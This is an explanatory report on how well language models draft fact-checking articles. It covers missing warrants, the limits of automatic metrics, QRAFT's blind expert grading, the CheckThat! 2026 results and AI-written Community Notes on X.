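Human readers don't always agree on what a claim implies. In the 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, two annotators wrote questions for each claim after reading the same explanation by a fact-checker. In a sample of 50 claims, 18.4% of the questions had no equivalent in the other annotator's set. The researchers treated this as high agreement, and it probably was for such an open task. Annotators who had seen only the claim might well have differed more.

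People also disagree about verdicts. Xu reports that AVeriTeC's annotators reached a kappa of 0.619, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree 40% of the time by chance, that kappa means they agreed about 77% of the time. The AVeriTeC paper doesn't report a separate figure for conflicting or cherry-picked claims, which are probably among the hardest to label. Some of the disagreements may be about the quality of the evidence rather than the meaning of the claim.

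More discussion or context doesn't necessarily remove such differences. Xu cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people kept disagreeing about what a text implies even when researchers collected more ratings and varied the context.

Team approval and sentence-length verdicts help some organisations deal with this. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that his team members "have different points of view", so their agreement makes bias less likely. In a full sentence, a fact-checker can say that the minister's figure is right but does not show that her government caused the fall. A machine-written draft can therefore differ from the published article on what she meant without being wrong. An editor can check the draft against the interview if someone kept the transcript.

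## Summarising the evidence instead of arguing the verdict

A draft can interpret a claim correctly, cite the best sources and report them accurately, and still leave readers unsure why the verdict follows. P3 complained to Sahnan and colleagues that AI systems only summarise. In the burglary example, such a system would report that police recorded a 20% fall and that burglaries had been falling at the same pace for a decade. To argue the verdict, it would also have to explain that the 20% figure is accurate but misleading, because a decline that continued at the same pace gives no reason to credit the new government.

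Struß and colleagues, who organise the CheckThat! competition, consider this an especially serious fault of machine-written articles. Three of them also worked on QRAFT, so their finding is not independent of it.

### The parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out the usual vocabulary for describing arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). An argument has a conclusion, which he called the claim, and facts that support it. The warrant is the reasoning that connects those facts to the conclusion. Toulmin also included a qualifier, which limits how firmly the conclusion holds, and a rebuttal, which covers the circumstances in which it would fail. In a fact-check, the claim in Toulmin's sense is the verdict, not the public statement under review.

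| Part | Burglary example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The minister's figure is misleading |
| Evidence | Burglaries have fallen 20% since May 2023, and fell at the same pace for a decade before |
| Warrant | A decline that continues at its old pace is no evidence that a new government caused it |
| Answer to the counter-argument | Burglaries might have risen without the new patrols, but the minister offered no evidence of that |
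| Qualifier | The figures do not prove that the patrols had no effect |

Writers often don't explain how the evidence supports a verdict, because readers can work it out themselves. If a post says that a bridge has collapsed, a photograph of today's traffic crossing it needs little comment. A "misleading" verdict usually needs more explanation, because the evidence may seem to support the claim.

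Writing out a warrant also makes a weak one easier to challenge. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an academic reviewer who rejects a paper because its topic is already well studied. The unstated rule is that reviewers should reject all papers on well-studied topics, and few researchers would defend that rule without exceptions.

A Polish fact-checker interviewed by Warren and colleagues writes the summary at the top of an article as an ordered list of arguments, followed by the verdict. Together, the arguments must completely justify the verdict, and if they don't, "then we stop and work on the article more". Suppose the verdict is "misleading", and the two arguments are that police recorded a 20% fall in burglaries and that a household survey agrees. Both are true and relevant, but they support a verdict of "true". To justify "misleading", the writer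 has to add the earlier trend and explain what it implies.

Small models often fail a simpler version of this test. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) checked whether the text a model cited for a "supported" verdict was enough to establish the claim. On one collection of claims, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right verdict 67.4% of the time, but the cited text established the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. Sometimes a model cites a passage on the right topic but about a different date. It may also combine documents that each support part of the claim but describe different events. The experiment covered only small open models and "supported" verdicts, so it doesn't show how often the evidence cited in a larger model's article fails to establish the verdict.

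### The carbon dioxide draft

The experts who read QRAFT's articles gave Sahnan and colleagues a clear example of a missing warrant. The claim was that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. QRAFT's article reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels, but did not explain how this related to the share of the gas in the air that is due to human activity. A draft with that fault might read like this:

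> Burning fossil fuels releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Oceans, plants and soils also release the gas. Its concentration in the atmosphere is now about 425 parts per million. The claim that atmospheric carbon dioxide is natural is false.

A sceptical reader could accept all three facts and still believe the claim. Natural sources release many times more carbon dioxide than people do, so 38 billion tonnes might make little difference. An argued version has to deal with that objection. The italics mark the step that was missing:

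> Much of the carbon dioxide in the air is natural, but about a third of it is there because of human activity. The concentration was about 280 parts per million before the industrial era and is about 425 today. *Burning fossil fuels adds about 38 billion tonnes a year, yet the amount in the air rises by only about 20 billion. Oceans, plants and soils must therefore absorb more than they release, so they cannot be the source of the rise.* Natural sources emit far more than people do, but natural processes remove even more than those sources emit.

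The warrant is a piece of bookkeeping:

yearly rise = human emissions + natural emissions − natural absorption

With the rounded figures above, 20 = 38 + natural emissions − natural absorption, so natural absorption exceeds natural emissions by about 18 billion tonnes a year. Adding emissions from deforestation would widen the gap. A publishable version would also link each figure to the body that measured it, such as the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which tracks the concentration.

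The subtraction is easy, and most language models could do it on request. The harder part is probably recognising that readers need it.

### How explanation came to mean summary

One likely cause is the way researchers first set up the task. Truong and Tian recount that Atanasova and colleagues treated explanation as a form of summarisation in 2020, when they had a model pick sentences from a finished fact-check. A professional had already written the argument, so a good selection of sentences could preserve it. Systems that work from the evidence documents lose that advantage. A police spreadsheet contains no argument about the minister's claim, so even a perfect summary of it will lack the warrant.

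Explanations also had a narrower purpose then. Sahnan and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Kotonya and Toni for the traditional view that an explanation gives the rationale for a model's decision. A fact-checking article, by contrast, has to guide a reader through an investigation.

Sahnan and colleagues tried the older approach by training PRIMERA, a summarisation model, on 5,964 examples, each pairing a set of evidence pages with the article an expert had written from them. PRIMERA scored 0.20 on FactScore, which measures the share of statements that the expert articles support, while GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt scored 0.74. PRIMERA is an older and weaker model, which must explain some of the gap, but training on thousands of expert articles did not make it write like an expert.

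This history explains less about the general-purpose chatbots that P3 had used, because nobody had built them to summarise fact-checks. They may produce a summary simply because they are asked to explain a verdict from a set of documents. The developers of some newer systems also ask for something close to a summary. Hasan and colleagues instruct their writing model to "walk through the evidence", with one or two sentences for each supporting point, which leaves little room to explain why a point matters.

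### What word-overlap scores miss

Treating explanation as summarisation also lets researchers use the standard score for summaries, ROUGE, which dates from 2004. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a draft shares with a reference text written by a person:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the draft + words in the reference)

Suppose the expert's sentence is "Burglaries were already falling, so the figure does not show that the government caused the fall." It has 16 words. Two possible draft sentences, each with 15 words, get very different scores:

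| Draft sentence | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Burglaries were already falling, so the figure does show that the government caused the fall." | 15 | 0.97 |
| "Since the decline began years earlier, nobody can credit ministers with it on this evidence." | 1 | 0.06 |

The first sentence drops "not", which reverses the expert's argument, but it gets a nearly perfect score. The second gets almost nothing, although it makes the expert's argument in different words.

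Leaving out a warrant barely lowers the score of a long article. A draft that copied a 2,105-word article, the average length in the competition's test set, but left out a 20-word warrant would have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.995.

BERTScore, a newer measure, compares words by meaning, so it treats paraphrases more fairly, but a text can still score well for covering the right topic. Sahnan and colleagues built a deliberately crude baseline that joined three sentences from each document, chosen for their similarity to the claim. It scored 0.83 on BERTScore, while GPT-4o-mini's full articles scored 0.79. The researchers warn that such measures can penalise a good article for differing in style from the single reference.

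A missing warrant can lower CheckThat!'s entailment score only slightly. The score compares the content of a draft with the expert article in both directions. An expert article of 99 sentences, for example, makes 33 three-sentence chunks. If the draft fails to match only the chunk with the warrant, the average across those chunks falls by at most 0.03, and the combined score by half as much.

Scoring the warrants directly is difficult. Mori and colleagues had one language model write the missing warrant for each point in an academic review and another rate its plausibility. On 50 reviews, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human judgements of how well the reviewer supported the criticisms, where 1 is a perfect match. Counting the points that came with any evidence gave 0.45. But random plausibility ratings typically gave 0.68, so the model's ratings added almost nothing. On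 a larger set of 509 reviews, the correlation was 0.18 with the model's ratings and 0.09 with random ones, a clearer improvement but still a weak match.

### A rubric for evidence presentation

The fact-checkers who worked with Sahnan and colleagues helped design a five-point rubric that measures whether an article uses its evidence to argue for the verdict. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the burglary claim.

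| Score | Evidence presentation | A draft at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not discuss the evidence | Calls the figure misleading and mentions no data |
| 2 | Mostly summarises the sources | Describes the police figures, the survey and the earlier trend in turn |
| 3 | Mostly argues, but only summarises some sources | Explains why the earlier trend matters, but describes the survey without saying what it adds |
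| 4 | Argues throughout, with gaps in the logic | Denies the government credit because the fall began earlier, but never says whether it sped up |
| 5 | Argues accurately from the evidence to the verdict | Shows that the pace did not change, and explains why the figure therefore gives the government no credit |

Under this rubric, a list of accurate facts gets only 2 points, however many sources it cites. The score is less clear for an article with one missing step. A grader could treat the carbon dioxide draft as a summary and give it 2, or as an argument with a gap and give it 4. The rubric also doesn't mention counter-arguments, although an article can reach its verdict by sound steps and still ignore the objection most readers will have.

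Applying the rubric also takes judgement. The language model that graded QRAFT's articles scored them more than a point higher on average than the experts did, although the experts read articles on only 12 claims.

### Needless detail and repeated sources

The experts also found machine-written articles too elaborate. QRAFT and Storm, the system designed for Wikipedia-like articles, discussed the evidence thoroughly but included details that did not help to explain the verdict. These details made the articles harder to read and their arguments harder to follow, and Storm's articles were the worst in this respect.

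This fault is closely related to the missing warrant. A writer who knows how the evidence supports the verdict can cut the facts that the argument doesn't need. The carbon dioxide article needs the size of last year's emissions because the subtraction depends on it, but it doesn't need a breakdown by country. Without knowing which facts the argument needs, a model has little basis for leaving out anything on the right topic.

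Warren and colleagues concluded that explanations should keep the details readers need to repeat the check, even if this makes the explanations longer.

The drafts were also repetitive, because they tended to go through sources with similar information one by one. Experts usually combined such sources into a single argument and cited them all. A draft might use three sentences to report that the police, a household survey and a newspaper all found a 20% fall. An expert could write that "police records and a separate household survey both show a fall of about 20%", and drop the newspaper if it only repeated the police figure. The shorter version is also a better argument because it shows that two independent measurements agree.

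Some systems make this kind of merging difficult. Truong and Tian's program groups documents that cover the same point, which is the first thing a human would do. It uses the groups to select sentences, but then discards the groups and gives the writing model a flat list of sentences arranged by source. The prompt also includes at least one sentence from every relevant source, even one that adds nothing new.

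The competition's scoring also discourages merging. As Hasan and colleagues explain, a sentence gets credit for citation precision only if every source it cites is necessary. If the police data and the survey would each support the sentence alone, it gets no credit for citing both. Their system therefore removes citations that seem redundant. Under the IFCN's code, however, fact-checkers should use more than one source where possible. A team that tunes its system to this score may produce articles that don't show how well the evidence agrees.

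### Planning the argument before writing

Models can often state a warrant when asked. Mori and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues, who had GPT-4 identify the parts of arguments on general topics using Toulmin's model. Two experts judged 61.7% of its warrants acceptable, compared with 45.5% of those written by people. To be acceptable, a warrant had to explain the link fully, be non-trivial and be necessary for the conclusion. Fact-checking evidence is longer and messier, but the result suggests that drafts lack warrants partly because models aren't prompted to include them.

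*Odyssey* (2026) describes software that makes a model fill in a form with a claim, grounds, warrant, qualifier and rebuttal, then compares the answers with the source document. The software produced complete forms in seven test cases, on subjects ranging from company filings to scientific reasoning. Those cases tested the form-building program before the developers added a language model to inspect the arguments, so they don't show that a model would fill in the form well.

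Most systems for writing fact-checks plan the content rather than the argument. QRAFT's planning agent writes an outline, and removing the agent from the version without an editing stage lowered the entailment score only from 0.29 to 0.27. The planner that Hasan and colleagues built records the main reason for the verdict, three to six supporting points, quotations, links and caveats, but it has no field for why each point supports the verdict.

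The competition's baseline was a plain prompt to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The planned articles beat it on citation precision, 0.337 to 0.223, but had a lower entailment score, 0.245 to 0.298. Hasan and colleagues conclude that their articles support individual sentences but don't fully reproduce the expert's reasoning from evidence to verdict. Length may also have mattered, because their articles are far shorter and can't cover everything the experts' articles do.

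Giving the model the verdict does not solve the problem either, because the model must still produce the steps that lead to it. When Truong and Tian added the verdict to their prompt, citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210 on 200 claims, but the entailment score rose only from 0.298 to 0.311.

A system from 2025 comes closer to planning an argument because it starts from both sides of a claim. In *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, Altoe, Pinto and Pinto have GPT-4o write ten yes-or-no questions about a claim, five assuming it is true and five assuming it is false, and explain why each question matters. For the claim that Wisconsin was the last US state to start paying Covid-related federal unemployment benefits, one question in the second group was whether another state started later, because that would directly counter the claim. This explanation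 is a warrant, and the model writes it before it has any evidence.

The system then searches the web for each question, summarises what it finds and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A separate program predicts the verdict from how many of each answer the two groups contain. Because the program receives only these totals, it loses the information about which question got which answer. A single later state would disprove the Wisconsin claim, whatever the other nine answers were. Another model writes the article from the questions, the findings and the verdict. The paper doesn't list the warrants, which explain why the questions matter, among that model's inputs, so they may never reach the article.

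The researchers asked 103 journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, to assess summaries of the system's articles on five claims. The journalists found the summary's support for the verdict at least adequate in 85.7% of ratings and more than adequate in 54.6%. These results are encouraging for a system built on 2024 models, but the study didn't test a version without the two-sided questions, so it can't show whether the questions improved the ratings.

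### Whether reasoning models help

Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, might be well suited to finding a missing warrant. Sahnan and colleagues left it to future work to test them and to add a separate reasoning step to QRAFT. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether such models argue better in fact-checking articles.

The competition offers only weak evidence on whether reasoning models are better at supplying the warrant. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had an entailment score of 0.298, almost the same as the 0.295 that Truong and Tian achieved with Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model. However, the organisers gave GPT-5-mini only 4,000 characters from each source, and a missing warrant hardly changes the score. A reasoning model could also work out the warrant in its intermediate steps and then leave it out of the article.

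Researchers could test this directly by having one model draft explanations from the same claims and evidence, once with its reasoning switched on and once with it off. Fact-checkers who didn't know which setting produced each draft could then mark each fact that a draft states without explaining how it bears on the verdict.

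## How machine-written fact-checks score when people grade them

When Sahnan and colleagues had professional fact-checkers grade articles without knowing who or what had written them, the machine-written ones scored well below the human ones. On X, however, users rated short notes by a language model more favourably than notes by human contributors. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different models, different kinds of text and different graders.

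### How QRAFT produces an article

QRAFT divides the writing among three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. GPT-4o-mini acts as both planner and writer, and the larger GPT-4o acts as editor. They work through six steps:

1. The planner reads each evidence document and reduces it to bullet points that bear on the claim and the verdict.
2. It then turns these notes into an outline, following the list of preferences based on the expert interviews.
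3. The writer expands the outline into a draft, using the claim, the verdict and the notes. It never sees the preferences, because the outline is supposed to reflect them.
4. The planner checks the draft against the preferences. If the draft falls short, the planner changes the outline and the writer tries again, for up to five rounds.
5. The editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages, one at a time, then lists the changes it wants. The writer makes them.
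6. The editor repeats the questions and changes on the new draft until it has no more edits to suggest, or until it has completed five cycles.

For the burglary claim, the editor might ask how long burglaries had been falling before the minister's party took office. That question would expose the gap in the argument, but the writer can fill the gap only if it has the figure. According to the paper, the editor works from the draft and the earlier questions and answers, not from the source documents. The editor should therefore be better at spotting an unclear passage than a misread source, which a human editor could catch by opening the link.

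An article costs about 6.3 cents at these settings, and the first four steps account for about one cent of that. Cost is unlikely to stop even a small team from trying such a system. Three minutes of an editor's time, at $20 an hour, would cost about 16 times as much as the draft.

### QRAFT's lead on the automatic measures

The researchers first tested QRAFT on 1,227 claims. Fact-checkers published articles on 987 of them between November 2008 and March 2021, and Snopes covered the other 240 between October 2022 and August 2024. The researchers compared QRAFT mainly with Storm and a plain GPT-4o-mini prompt. They also adapted JustiLM, which writes paragraph-length justifications, by training it on 30 full articles.

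QRAFT scored highest on FactScore, the share of an article's statements that the expert-written articles support. The paper's text gives its lead over the next-best method as 11 points, but the overall table shows nine, with QRAFT at 0.83 and the plain prompt at 0.74. The 11-point figure may be the lead over Storm, which scored 0.72. QRAFT also led the plain prompt by 11 points on the 987 older claims alone.

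Another weakness of testing on the older claims is that GPT-4o-mini may have seen some of their fact-checks in training. Those fact-checks had been online for at least three years when OpenAI released the model in 2024. Seeing them in training would help every system built on the model, though, and QRAFT still led the plain prompt by nine points on the newer Snopes claims.

QRAFT did better on every automatic measure except the entailment score, which compares the content of a draft with that of the expert's article. It got 0.30 on that score, behind Storm at 0.32 and the plain prompt at 0.34, although the paper's introduction says it did better on all the automatic measures.

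### The blind grading

For the expert grading, the researchers collected 12 claims about climate change that organisations had already checked. QRAFT, Storm and the plain prompt each wrote an article on every claim. Each expert received a claim with the three machine-written articles and the published one, and graded each article from 1 to 5 on five aspects.

| Aspect | Human | QRAFT | Plain prompt | Storm |
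|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishability | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.00 |
| Evidence presentation | 4.79 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| Explains why the claim matters | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.66 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 3.50 |
| Relevance | 5.00 | 4.47 | 4.41 | 3.75 |

The experts rated publishability on a scale where 5 meant the article could be published as it was, 4 that it needed some edits, 3 that it could serve as a first draft, and 2 that it offered ideas about structure but the expert would rather write a new article from scratch. On this scale, the average human article was close to ready, QRAFT's and the plain prompt's were possible first drafts, and Storm's were not worth editing. In their comments, the experts were less positive about how much time even a QRAFT draft would save.

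The experts also ranked the four articles on each claim. They consistently put the human article first, most put QRAFT second, and Storm ranked lowest. The plain prompt's articles had a median rank of third, but their ranks varied a lot.

QRAFT's extra steps improved publishability only slightly. The paper doesn't report how many grades each article received, but the publishability averages are all consistent with one each. If so, QRAFT's 12 articles earned 39 points in total and the plain prompt's earned 38, so changing a single grade by one point could have erased the difference. The gap between QRAFT and the human articles would be 19 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

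The experts preferred QRAFT's articles to the human ones on one aspect, the explanation of why the claim was worth checking. This is probably because the researchers based QRAFT's preferences on the interviews, in which one expert had asked for such an explanation. Storm also beat the human articles on this aspect, although its articles were the least publishable. The result shows that a model can add a standard element when instructed to, but an editor who doesn't require that element may not value it.

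### Where the automated judge went wrong

The researchers also used Prometheus-2, a small language model (7 billion parameters) trained specifically for grading, to grade machine-written articles on every aspect except publishability. Its scores differ sharply from the experts' on evidence presentation, the aspect closest to P3's complaint that models summarise instead of arguing.

| Article | Automated judge | Experts |
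|---|---|---|
| QRAFT | 4.56 | 3.45 |
| Storm | 4.32 | 3.29 |
| Plain prompt | 4.11 | 3.62 |
| Human | Not graded | 4.79 |

The judge ranked QRAFT first and the plain prompt last, while the experts ranked the plain prompt first among the three systems. That reversal could easily be due to chance, because the experts' scores for QRAFT and the plain prompt differ by only 0.17 points. The size of the scores is more informative than the ranking. The judge scored all three systems above 4, so even a perfect human article could have beaten QRAFT by only 0.44 points, whereas the experts scored the human articles 1.34 points above QRAFT.

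The experts graded only the articles about climate change, so some of the gap between their grades and the judge's could come from the choice of claims. But Sahnan and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour text written by language models, and the judge's scores fit that pattern. A model may rate a long article with many figures and links as well argued even when the argument skips a step, as it does in QRAFT's article on carbon dioxide.

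QRAFT's editing stage raised the automated judge's score for ease of understanding from 4.15 to 4.77. The experts didn't grade a version without that stage, so it is unclear whether the edits helped human readers or mainly made the text score higher with another language model. A newsroom that wants to use an automated judge to choose between drafting tools should first check that the judge scores good human articles higher than machine drafts.

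### What 12 climate claims can show

Climate change is an unusual subject for a fact-checker because official measurements and scientific reviews are plentiful and many of the false claims are old. A claim about last night's debate or a local hospital would offer far less material, so the grades could overstate how well these systems do in general. But climate claims often need an explanation of cause and effect, which may have made the missing arguments more obvious.

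The comparison also favoured the human-written articles more than it seems. They had already been published, usually after someone else at the organisation had read them, while the machine-written articles were unedited drafts. A fact-checker's own first draft might also have scored below 4.83.

The experts weren't told the source of each article, but they may have recognised some. An experienced fact-checker might remember a published piece or notice a language model's elaborate style. Experts who already distrusted AI could then have marked the machine-written articles down. QRAFT's strong scores for relevance suggest that they didn't reject machine-written text outright.

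The largest limitation is now the age of the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both came out in 2024, and the researchers left stronger models to future work. No published study seems to have repeated the blind grading with the leading models of 2026. The grades are good evidence that the experts had reason to distrust the drafts available to them, but they don't measure how large the gap is today.

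### The 2026 competition

The CheckThat! competition's article-writing task reused claims from Sahnan and colleagues' study and produced a much larger set of machine-written articles. Of the 1,158 test claims, 686 came from PolitiFact, 253 from AFP, 171 from Snopes and the rest from FactCheck.org and USA Today.

The ranking averages four automatic measures, which the CheckThat! Lab's official page lists as the entailment score, citation recall, citation precision and evidence coverage. Citation recall counts cited sentences whose sources support them, while citation precision also penalises unnecessary sources.

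This ranking does not include fact-checkers' opinions. Struß and colleagues had planned a second ranking for writing quality, in which a language model would compare pairs of articles to produce chess-style ratings, but the task page lists only the four measures. The planned ranking would also have had the weaknesses of automated judges described above.

Galat and Rizoiu reproduce the final results, which list 11 teams. The baseline is the organisers' plain prompt to GPT-5-mini.

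| Rank | Team | Average | Entailment | Evidence coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | 0.546 | 0.278 | 0.563 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 2 | UTS | 0.484 | 0.341 | 0.996 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| 3 | DS GT CheckThat | 0.428 | 0.295 | 0.902 | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| 4 | Facty | 0.427 | 0.229 | 0.995 | 0.231 | 0.254 |
| 5 | UCPH RMT | 0.419 | 0.364 | 0.993 | 0.144 | 0.174 |
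| 8 | Sourceminds | 0.329 | 0.245 | 0.394 | 0.337 | 0.339 |
| – | Baseline | 0.272 | 0.298 | 0.329 | 0.223 | 0.240 |

Ten of the 11 teams had a higher average score than the baseline. Only four teams, not including the winner, beat it on entailment, which is the only measure that compares an article's content with the expert's. The team with the best entailment score came fifth because its citations were among the least accurate.

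Outsider won because of its citations. Galat and Rizoiu, the UTS team, suspect that Outsider left out any citation the scoring model was likely to reject, though they didn't test this. It would explain why Outsider cited only 56% of the documents but had more than twice UTS's citation precision. Leaving out doubtful citations could be good practice in a newsroom too, if the writer also removes or checks the sentence that needed the source.

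The results also depend on details of the scoring program. UTS's entry had a citation precision of 0.389 with the version available during the competition, but 0.299 after the organisers corrected how the program read citations. The model that scores citations, Llama-3.2-1B, is very small. When Galat and Rizoiu added the name of the fact-checking organisation to each cited sentence, precision and recall fell because the source pages did not mention the organisation that later reviewed them.

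### How the third-placed system worked

The third-placed system shows how a team can gain many points without improving the argument. Truong and Tian of the Georgia Institute of Technology built the four-stage system around the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The first stage sorts the documents into three groups. A document with fewer words than the claim counts as empty. The program scores how similar each remaining document is to the claim, and those below 0.25 count as website clutter. Only the rest go on to the next stage.

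The second stage picks up to ten sentences from each group of similar documents. It first takes the sentence in each document that is closest to the claim, then fills the remaining places with the next closest sentences. Like QRAFT's note-taking, this method could drop the evidence that burglaries were already falling, because it doesn't resemble the minister's claim.

In the third stage, the model writes the article in a single attempt, with no outline and no editor. The prompt tells it to use only the evidence provided and to cite a source after every sentence that draws on it.

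The fourth stage uses fixed rules to correct brackets in the citations and replace file names with web addresses. If the article mentions a file without citing it properly, the program adds the citation as a separate sentence at the end. Truong and Tian acknowledge that this step doesn't check whether a source supports anything in the article.

Their average was 0.156 higher than the baseline's, and evidence coverage alone accounts for 0.143 of that. More resource-intensive methods of choosing sentences made almost no difference in their trials. They conclude that better handling of evidence did not bring the article's reasoning closer to the expert's, and suggest adding agents that plan the argument and revise the draft, much as QRAFT does.

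Hasan and colleagues, who came eighth as Sourceminds, did include a revision step. Their program sends a draft back only if it has fewer than three citations, uses fewer than two sources or contains a substantial factual sentence without a citation. A well-cited draft with no argument would pass. Another program then searches for sources for any uncited sentences, so some citations are found after the model has written the sentence, whereas a fact-checker normally finds the source first.

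These entries used much weaker models than the best available in 2026, and the second-placed entry didn't use a model to write any prose. The competition is therefore more informative about the scoring than about how well a current model could write, and its results neither confirm nor overturn the experts' grades.

### Machine-written notes on X

The best evidence against the fact-checkers' distrust comes from Community Notes, X's system of short corrections. Contributors write notes and rate one another's work. A note appears to everyone only if enough contributors whose ratings usually differ find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to submit AI-written notes, which are labeled as such.

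In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own system on the live platform from November 2025 to January 2026. Their study, first released in April 2026, covers 1,614 machine-written notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

Their system started with posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. One model, Grok-4-fast, searched the web and X for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a note was justified. It wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because they didn't seem misleading, and none for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. For the rest, it wrote a note of up to 280 characters with at least one link. Programs then checked that the links worked and that the note did not sound like opinion.

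Contributors across the political spectrum rated the machine-written notes more favourably. X's program places each rater on a scale that Li and Bakker treat as a rough measure of political leaning. These are the average shares of ratings that called a note helpful:

| Raters | Machine-written notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

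Yet a smaller share of the machine-written notes (13.07%, compared with 18.02% of the human notes) reached the "helpful" status that puts a note on public display. Timing explains at least part of this. The system could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived late. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's program holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the shares were nearly equal, at 27.9% for the model and 27.0% for people. Only 1.12% of all the machine-written notes received a "not helpful" status, compared with 4.13% of the human ones.

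The advantage shrinks when the same person judges both kinds of note. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which a contributor had rated a machine-written and a human note on the same post. The contributor gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these cases, rated the machine-written note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. This suggests that users found the machine-written notes at least as acceptable as the human ones, and perhaps slightly better. That is still far from what the experts found with articles.

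### Where the notes did worse

The model's advantage was largest on health and medicine, followed by conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. It was close to zero on posts about AI-generated content, where the system had no tool for tracing or analysing images. The model also had no clear advantage on science and technology. That category includes climate change, the subject of the blind grading, but it covers too many other topics for a direct comparison.

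The ratings miss some of the system's weaknesses because they only cover posts where it wrote a note. When it wrote none because it had found too little evidence, human contributors later wrote notes on 45% of the posts. The figure was 94% for sports posts and 73% for AI-generated content. People evidently found evidence for many of these posts, or at least enough to persuade them to write a note. This fits P4's worry that a model may not know where to look or what a piece of evidence means.

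Raters could also tick reasons for their verdict. They were more likely to credit machine-written notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. But when raters found fault with a machine-written note, they said it wasn't needed 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the model took a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally. P3 had predicted much the same problem, that AI would confuse what someone said with what they meant. The system made this mistake even though it looked up how other users had reacted to each post, partly to avoid it.

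X now relies heavily on AI to write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones and 30% had only human-written ones. In February 2026, X also introduced a format in which Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

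Miller and his co-authors work on Community Notes, the product they are describing. Their figures are good evidence that AI can write many helpful notes, but not that its average note is better than a person's. The Community Writer picks posts that are likely to earn a helpful note, drafts several versions, and deletes notes that start to collect poor ratings. One of its models was also specially trained on Community Notes data, so it has learned what raters tend to approve.

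### Why a helpful note is not a publishable article

Community Notes contributors judge whether a note adds something useful to a post, and they can rate it without opening the links. A tick for "good sources" may therefore mean only that the source has a good reputation. An editor needs to know that the cited page supports the sentence, because the editor is deciding whether an organisation can put its name to an article and defend every sentence in it.

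Length matters as well. Li and Bakker's machine-written notes averaged 36 words, while the human articles in the CheckThat! test set average 2,105. A good note on the minister's burglary claim could read:

> Police figures do show a 20% fall, but burglaries had been falling at the same pace for ten years before May 2023. The figure is not evidence that the government caused the decline.

With a link to the police data, this would fit within the limit, and it explains how the evidence leads to the verdict. An article would also have to report what the minister was asked, compare the police figures with the household survey and address her argument about new patrols. A model that can give one good reason in two sentences may still fail to sustain a coherent argument over two thousand words.

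A system that writes notes can also skip difficult cases. Li and Bakker's declined to write notes for more than a third of the posts it was given, and it never had to explain why a claim was true. QRAFT had to write about every claim it received, including those rated "mostly true" or "mixture". A bad draft also causes less trouble on X. Most notes never reach the public, whether a person or a model wrote them, and many volunteers share the work of dealing with a bad one. In a newsroom, one editor has to read the whole failed draft.

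Some notes also rest on work that professionals have already done. Snopes was among the ten sites that Li and Bakker's system cited most, appearing in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% of the human ones. In those cases, the model could adopt a fact-checker's reasoning, whereas someone writing the first article about a claim has to work it out themselves.

In other ways, the notes were the harder test. Li and Bakker's system had to find evidence and decide whether a post was misleading, while QRAFT received both the documents and the verdict. The notes also had to satisfy people with opposing politics, because even an accurate note will probably never appear if it angers half its readers. A fact-checking article can be published without that agreement.

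## Checking a machine draft: what fact-checkers require and whether it saves time

Before an organisation publishes a machine-written draft, someone has to check it. A better model makes fewer errors, but the editor still doesn't know where the remaining ones are. If a draft has 50 factual sentences and 98% of such sentences are correct, one is wrong on average, and the editor may have to check all 50 to find it. The value of a draft therefore depends on how quickly a person can check it and whether people check it when they are in a hurry.

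### Why accuracy alone would not end the distrust

A Polish fact-checker interviewed by Warren and colleagues objected to AI tools on philosophical grounds. He was discussing software that detects manipulated images and video, but his argument also applies to written drafts. He argued that because nobody can see how such a system reaches its output, there is "no reason to trust it unconditionally". The system may supply a justification, but in his view the user has no "warrant" for believing it. He used "warrant" to mean grounds for relying on whoever supplied the belief, which differs from Toulmin's use of the word.

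Suppose a colleague and a model write identical paragraphs about the minister's burglary claim. The editor knows how the colleague works and can ask her why she left out a newspaper report. If the editor asks the model, it will generate a plausible explanation that may not describe how it produced the paragraph.

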